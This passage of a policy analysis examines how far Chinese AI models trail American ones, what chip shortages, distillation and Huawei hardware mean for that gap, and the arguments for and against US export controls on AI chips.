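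It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and now finds a smaller one, while Epoch AI's estimate has risen slightly from the three-month average in its earlier study. About six months is a sensible working figure for 2026.

### Open models, private tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI and AISI measured open models, which are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones because OpenAI and Google also publish some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. The gap between the best open and best Chinese models seemed small in early 2026, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus had an ECI of 149.1, below that of the open Kimi K2.6. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would fall further behind even if Chinese capability had not changed.

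Public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched models that were about eight months old. (DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.) Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private software test, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

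The online analysis *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap into nearly eight months. Private tests can overstate the gap if an outside company hosts the open model badly. CAISI avoided this by running the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of their developers' published scores.

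Customers may also care less about the hardest tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic a lot of money.

Unreleased American models make the true gap longer. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it publicly, the lag in capability is three months longer than the lag in releases. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. It scored 57% on CAISI's test of building software exploits, compared with 38% for the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies hold models back too, but the start-ups have less reason to wait. They are unprofitable and need new releases to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

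### How a shortage slows a developer

Smaller training runs are the best-documented effect. Epoch AI's estimates show how little computation Chinese developers use:

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
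| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, although Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The phone maker Xiaomi used even less than DeepSeek for its MiMo-V2-Flash of December 2025. That model has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that V3.2 had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

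More computation does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored only one point higher, though xAI released it five months earlier.

A shortage of chips for experiments is much harder to document. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described it at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its computing power to meet delivery demands. A team in that position will test fewer ideas, and some of its training runs will fail when a small trial could have prevented it.

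Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power. DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much computing power for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, as for V3.2's main training run. But post-training can help a developer that lacks a large cluster. Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and attributed every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Much of post-training is inference, which H20s and Ascends handle better than large training runs. If the base model limits what post-training can add, Z.ai can't keep improving its models this way indefinitely.

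A chip shortage can delay a release even when it does not make the model worse. Tencent has told analysts that updates to its Hunyuan models will come later, and Ahmed reports a delay at Z.ai. DeepSeek took sixteen months to get from V3 to V4, releasing only upgrades of the older base model in between. Chip shortages probably explain part of that wait, but DeepSeek has not said how much.

Customers notice a shortage of inference chips first. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that a lack of high-end computing power limited how many requests the Pro version could handle, and said the price should fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived.

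Low prices can hide the shortage's effects. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's comparison is fairer because it used GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with similar ability. Depending on the benchmark, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

Limits on serving users reduce revenue, which eventually slows research as well. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

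### Why the lag is not longer

DeepSeek's efficiency is real but easy to exaggerate. The company reported in 2024 that V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800 hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Completing them in the reported hours would mean each chip averaged a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is plausible.

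V4's training run was larger than V3's. DeepSeek reports that the Pro version has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At V3's speed and price, the run would have cost about $16 million. It used less than half as many operations as GPT-4's training run three years earlier.

Efficient techniques explain how a small training run can produce a good model, but American companies can use them too, and DeepSeek publishes many of its own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and took almost the same amount of computation to train. Qwen3 scored five points higher on the ECI. Part of that lead may come from tuning to public benchmarks, so the lead is only modest evidence that Chinese developers are more efficient.

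Distillation means training one model on another's output. A developer can copy a stronger model's answers and the reasoning behind them, or use that model to grade its own model's attempts. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The accusation covered six companies, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that distillation was not the only explanation for their progress.

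In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Even at 5,000 tokens each, that is 80 billion tokens, or 0.25% of DeepSeek V4's training data. Copying on that scale can't replace the main training run, but it could help a lot in post-training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If distillation explained most of China's progress, MiniMax should have been well ahead of DeepSeek, unless Anthropic missed much of DeepSeek's copying.

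In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts at building exploits, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the gap. American companies block many dangerous requests, so there may be few good examples for a Chinese developer to copy. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, which doesn't fit this pattern.

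Chinese developers also learn from published research and from seeing what works for other developers. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. Knowing that an approach works saves a developer many experiments, which helps most when chips are scarce.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls distillation and these other benefits "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. It estimates China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them, compared with 6 to 7 now.

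Hardware accounts for some of the rest. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia sold legally until October 2023, and the large internet companies are believed to hold big stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad cuts the American lead to less than fivefold, which shortens the expected lag from about 20 months to 16 on the conversion used earlier. Subtracting another seven months for drafting leaves nine, close to the eight that CAISI measured for V4. This rough arithmetic suggests that China's position does not depend on extraordinary efficiency.

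Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What to expect if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Efficient design | Chinese models beat American ones with equal training computation on private tests |
| Distillation | All Chinese developers slow down when American companies block copying, even those with plenty of chips |
| Published research | Chinese developers take longer to match methods that American companies keep secret |
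| Chips bought earlier | The largest Chinese training runs stop growing as those chips age |
| Rented clusters | Start-ups slow down after February 2027, while companies with their own chips keep pace |

If the gap widens in 2027, the cause could be the November rule restricting rented chips or American companies' crackdown on distillation, since both are happening at the same time. Comparing Chinese companies would help distinguish between them. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall behind while Alibaba and ByteDance do not, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause.

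### Training on Ascend and running on Ascend

A model that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips may have been trained entirely on Nvidia's, a distinction that headlines often omit. When Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, it listed Ascend among the Chinese chips it used for inference, and some reports then said the model was trained on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek V4 also runs on Ascend, but before its release an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official did not publish the evidence.

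Huawei has shown that training a large model on Ascend is possible. In 2025 its engineers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed, close to the one-third that DeepSeek got from its H800s. But Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer, and the company has an interest in advertising the result. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend, but image models are usually much smaller than frontier language models.

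The best-known failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips was DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company could not complete a successful training run for R1's successor on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

Hardware faults disrupt training more than inference. If a chip fails while serving users, the operator can send the request to another chip, but a failure during training can interrupt the whole run, and a small numerical error can spread through the model. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. An Ascend 910C has about 60% of an H100's real performance, so matching that cluster would take about 27,300 of them. If each were as reliable as an H100, the run would be interrupted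 roughly every two hours.

Software makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips. Nvidia's CUDA includes debugging tools and fast, well-tested routines for most neural network calculations. Huawei's CANN needs an equivalent of each routine, and a single slow one can delay every training step. DeepSeek wrote some of V3's communication code at a level below CUDA to improve performance on Nvidia's H800. That code doesn't work on Huawei's Ascend chips, so developers who have optimized their code most heavily for Nvidia may have to rewrite the most.

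The incentives have changed, though. Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA to CANN, and Hindustan Times expects Alibaba to train Qwen increasingly on chips from its own T-Head unit. As more people use these systems, they should find and fix more of the faults. Once a company has rewritten its software, it has less reason to go back to Nvidia. A published account of training a frontier language model on Ascend would be much better evidence of progress than another announcement that a model runs on it.

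### Forecasts for 2027

Ahmed reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Even this pessimistic forecast is fairly mild, because if the lag grew from six and a half months to nine over 2027, Chinese developers would still advance at about 80% of the American pace. Losing all rented computing power would add about four months by the earlier conversion, making the lag slightly longer than the forecast's nine months.

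The forecast assumes that American training runs keep growing, that BIS refuses most licences for rented chips, and that American companies succeed in blocking distillation. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, called the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term. Start-ups would suffer most because they have smaller stocks of chips and less revenue.

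Others expect China to keep up. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it would not take that long. Both spoke before the November rule. The case for their view now depends on Huawei delivering its new chips on time, developers getting their training software to work on them, and post-training continuing to improve models without much larger runs. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might also be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could ease the shortage by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong.

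If a Chinese model that began training after February 2027 matches an American model less than six months old on CAISI's or AISI's private tests, that would count against the forecast of a wider gap. The optimists' view would be weaker if no Chinese model had matched Claude Fable 5 on such tests by mid-2027, a year after its release. Both comparisons also depend on American release schedules. If American companies hold new models back for longer safety tests, the measured lag will shrink even if Chinese developers have made no extra progress.

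## How to weigh the arguments for and against the controls

US officials have given three main purposes for the export controls, and each needs its own test. Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, which would be a failure if the goal was to keep China years behind but might not matter if the goal was to trade chips for minerals.

### What the controls are for

BIS presented its first AI chip controls, in October 2022, mainly as a way to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had set a broader aim (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New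 Chip Export Controls Explained*).

CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) calls this a major change. Under the old policy, the government blocked a sale if the product had a likely military use, or if the sale would weaken an American lead in commercial technology with possible military uses.

The Trump administration has also used the controls to bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 restrictions were a negotiating chip in trade talks. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit deal in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

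| Purpose | What success would look like | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow military uses | Chinese forces and their suppliers lack the chips for particular systems | For some systems, a few hundred smuggled chips |
| Keep a lead in frontier AI | Chinese models are further behind than they would otherwise be | Access to very large clusters, at home or abroad |
| Gain bargaining power | China gives up something valuable in return for relief | A counter-threat that China is willing to carry out |

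The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found at Chinese universities and research institutes would be of little use for training a frontier model, but they might be plenty for a laboratory that simulates weapons. The controls could therefore keep China behind in frontier AI and still do little to slow its military.

Using the controls to keep a lead also conflicts with using them to bargain, because a control is only useful in a negotiation if the president is willing to lift it. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills now in Congress would write the controls into law, so that a future president could not trade them away.

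Officials may also have motives they don't state. The Commerce Department said the November 2026 rule would bring remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The rule could work whatever the motive, but officials may enforce it less strictly once the scandal fades.

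### The case for the controls

As a way to keep a lead, the controls make sense only if four things are true:

1. Computing power limits how capable a frontier model can be.
2. The controls reduce the computing power China has.
3. China cannot soon replace what it loses.
4. The resulting lead is worth its cost.

**Does computing power limit capability?** McGuire thinks China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves computing power as the main American advantage. He says the computation used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018.

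DeepSeek is the usual example cited against the controls, since it built good models with relatively few chips. CSIS replied with Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about 3 times as efficient each year, while computing resources grow by a factor of 4.6. Over four years, the effective computing power of a developer with a fixed number of chips would grow by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the developer's computing resources also grew, the factor would be (3 × 4.6)⁴, or about 36,000. CSIS calls this calculation highly oversimplified, but it is right that efficient methods also help developers with many chips, who usually use the savings to build better models.

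Still, China's measured lag is about six months, compared with the roughly 20 months that America's sevenfold advantage in computing power should have produced. Computing power does limit capability, but followers can make up much of the difference by learning from the leader. CSIS's Barath Harithas adds that China could look for methods that need less hardware, or train one model across several data centres.

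**Do the controls reduce China's supply of advanced chips?** The first version did very little. According to CSIS, US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia modified finished A100s by blowing tiny electrical fuses, normally used to disable faulty parts, to slow the chips' links to other chips. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months before the fix exceeded $9 billion, though not all of the chips were for AI.

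Smuggling is the other obvious weakness. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that computers with restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

Leaky controls can still have a large effect. Before October 2022, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If Chinese buyers had acquired a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, China would have had about 4 million at the start of 2026 instead of 2 million, so the controls may have halved its stock. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's revenue also included graphics cards for games, and Chinese companies might not have kept up with American spending. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. McGuire attributes the difference mainly to the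 chip shortage, but Chinese companies also have less money.

**Can China replace the missing chips?** McGuire calculated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by then, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

A common reply is that China has caught up in other industries that looked difficult. Harithas points out that BYD became a leading maker of electric cars without first mastering petrol engines, and that Huawei overtook older telecoms companies by concentrating on internet telephony. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

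In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire answers that chips are the hardest product for China to make alone because it cannot buy the machines that make them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, adds that Chinese electric car and solar companies faced weak or inattentive competitors, while Huawei and SMIC are competing in an industry that is drawing heavy investment from around the world. Ren's target is consistent with this, since China could reach 70% and still lack EUV lithography.

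McGuire expected Huawei to release no chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei now plans to release one, the 960DT, early that year. Production volume is a bigger obstacle, as Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's. China is very unlikely to replace the missing chips by 2028, but whether it could do so by the mid-2030s is much less certain.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how much of the lead they created. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings. If China would have had twice as many chips without the controls, they account for one of those doublings, or 36% of the gap. The same share of a six-month lag is about two months. This estimate is crude and leaves out effects that have yet to appear, including those of the November rule.

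The value of a two-month delay depends on whether rivals can catch up with the leader in AI. According to Harithas, strategic planners think the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, will dominate for a century. On that view, even a short lead could be decisive. If rivals can instead copy each advance within months, as they have so far, the controls need to delay China by much more than two months to justify large costs.

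### Did the controls create Huawei's chip business?

Huang has long argued that the controls strengthen the companies they are supposed to hold back. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on an earnings call, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against a stricter policy. With Nvidia gone, Huawei has a protected home market in which to expand, improve its chips and set standards.

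But Huawei's chip business and the Big Fund, the state's main chip investment programme, are both older than the AI chip controls. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, which TSMC manufactured. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse.

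The main change after 2022 was in demand. Chinese internet companies had little reason to choose Huawei when they could buy better chips from Nvidia, and now Huawei has more orders than it can fill. The stock market's reaction to the November rule fits this pattern. NDTV Profit reported that shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% the next day, while SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers, so both sides of the argument could be right.

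Memory and chipmaking tools limit Huawei's output, so extra orders do not immediately produce extra chips. But those orders let Huawei raise prices and invest more, and they bring in customers who find faults in its software. Any boost the controls give Huawei should therefore be larger in 2030 than in 2026.

A fair counterfactual has to specify which restrictions are missing:

- With no restrictions since 2019, Huawei would probably still use TSMC and have better chips than it does now. It would depend on Taiwan, but it would be a stronger competitor to Nvidia.
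- With Huawei still cut off from TSMC and the best tools, but Nvidia free to sell in China, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money. Huang's argument is much more convincing in this case.

The comparison also has to start before the AI chip controls of October 2022. The United States restricted the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which gave Beijing good reason to fear further restrictions. A comparison that starts in October 2022 would attribute investments to the AI chip controls that Beijing had already decided to make. Beijing might also have pushed companies to buy Chinese chips even if the United States had imposed no restrictions.

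Someone can also consistently oppose the controls on chips and support those on chipmaking equipment, since a ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, while the equipment controls limit how many Huawei can supply. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to the American lead.

Chinese commentators disagree about how much American policy matters. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that self-reliance was "an unstoppable trend" whether the United States tightened or eased its controls. If he is right, Huang's argument fails, because selling more Nvidia chips would not slow Huawei down. Experts in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) warned that tighter controls would speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. Both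 claims are convenient for Beijing, because each gives Washington a reason to think new controls are pointless.

### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

A related argument is that the United States should sell China good chips but not the best ones. Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei would lose customers, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply. In a podcast quoted by The Korea Times, Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's.

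Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the argument in January 2026: "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips." He thinks China will build its own industry whatever happens, and that selling it chips gives it a large boost in the meantime. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, just as Nvidia would profit from the sales.)

The timing also supports Amodei's argument, because China would get the computing power from H200s at once, while the United States would have to wait years for any leverage. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so in 2026 H200s would mostly have added to Huawei's chips rather than replaced them. McGuire considered sales of 3 million H200s that year. Chinese designers should make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so those sales would have nearly quadrupled China's new supply.

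Using that leverage would also weaken it. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with little warning, and a Chinese company that remembers this will want a second supplier even if it prefers Nvidia.

President Trump may extend the policy to newer chips. He suggested in November 2026 that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That plan is close to the "couple of generations ahead" policy that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. McGuire also objects that selling chips slightly better than China's best gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider gave the example of Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, and McGuire agreed that it was false.

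### Two readings of Beijing's refusal

The Chinese government has allowed in only a few tens of thousands of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell. Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite this as evidence for their position.

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The United States then offered the much faster H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. It may now be holding out for Blackwell chips. But if every refusal is taken as a sign that China wants better chips, it is hard to see what evidence would count against McGuire's explanation.

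Chinese companies badly want H200s, and Beijing has reportedly considered allowing some for training, where domestic chips are weakest. A critic of the controls would therefore also have trouble arguing that China no longer needs American chips because the controls forced it to develop its own.

The refusal weakens the dependence argument most, because a country can't become dependent on chips that its government won't let in. It also weakens the argument that every licence would add to China's computing power, since most of the licensed chips have not reached mainland data centres.

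Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress in AI now to protect its chip industry. It could do so partly because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad. The February 2027 deadline for existing rental services should therefore be a better test of that willingness. If Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong soon afterwards, it was probably relying on rented chips. If it still refuses, protecting Huawei matters more to it than most American analysts have assumed.

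### Lost sales and strained alliances

Huang has complained that China's $50 billion AI market is "effectively closed" to American companies. Nvidia's loss is smaller than that, because while chips are scarce it can sell most of what China doesn't buy to someone else. McGuire says it can barely keep up with American demand. The loss would become more serious if demand elsewhere weakened. Chips made specially for China are harder to sell elsewhere, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025, mostly for H20s and parts it could no longer use.

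Supporters of chip sales to China also argue that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Nvidia is not short of money, which weakens this argument.

The controls have also strained relations with friendly countries. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the MATCH Act, which could force ASML to give up more business. The November rule treats Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as likely smuggling routes and makes importing chips easier for American-owned companies than for local companies. The day after BIS announced the rule, Trump was in Manila promoting closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Resentment in South-East Asia could make the controls less effective, because BIS has few inspectors there and needs local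 governments' help to find diverted chips.

### Retaliation with minerals

China can answer chip controls by withholding the raw materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | New US controls on HBM and chipmaking tools |
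| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | Trump's worldwide tariffs |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths | BIS's Affiliates Rule, and continuing disputes over tariffs |

Of China's restrictions on mineral exports, only the December 2024 ban is clearly a harm caused by the chip controls. China would probably have restricted some rare earths in response to tariffs even without the chip controls.

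The threat is credible because China dominates several of these markets. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The newspaper says China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in 2025. Trump says the United States will have everything it needs within ten months, which looks very optimistic for gallium.

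China suspended its ban on critical mineral exports after the truce of late 2025. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the rest of China's control system was still in place. American buyers need licences, and China still prohibits exports to the US military.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry responded to the rule by accusing the United States of having "generalized the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

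The complaint about national security has some basis, because a policy of keeping the largest possible lead covers chatbots and office software as well as weapons. But China justifies its own controls in much the same way. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, says in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that China's controls safeguard national security and help prevent international instability.

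So far, Beijing has been milder in practice than in its statements. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Zhou called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension is for only two months, so Beijing can use the threat again soon. If it does, it may be hard to tell which American policy it is responding to, because Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China the day after the extension.

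The controls have a poor record as a source of bargaining power. In 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a deal that restored supplies of minerals, some of which China had withheld in response to earlier chip controls.

### Would an American lead make AI safer?

Amodei's case against selling chips to China is partly about safety. In his January essay, he argued that denying China chips could slow it by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

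A six-month lead would leave little time for extra care, and American companies would have to agree to use it that way. Anthropic might be half a year ahead of its Chinese competitors, but it can't slow down by half a year if OpenAI and Google keep going. The controls can give the United States some time, but only an agreement or a law would stop American companies from using that time to race each other.

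However, a slowdown by American companies might shrink their lead by less than the time they lost. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so if American companies paused, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

Other writers think the contest itself is dangerous. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a China analyst, argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither the US nor China could win an AI arms race and that they should work together on the risks. NDTV Profit warned before the November summit that the chip dispute could affect the first official talks between the two countries on AI safety. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

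The two governments agreed to hold those talks after four years of controls, so the controls have not made discussion impossible. A binding agreement would be harder. If it limited the size of training runs, each country would need a good idea of how many chips the other had, and the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to hide theirs. Tracking software of the kind Nvidia is introducing could help count them, but Beijing would have to trust it, and Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its chips.
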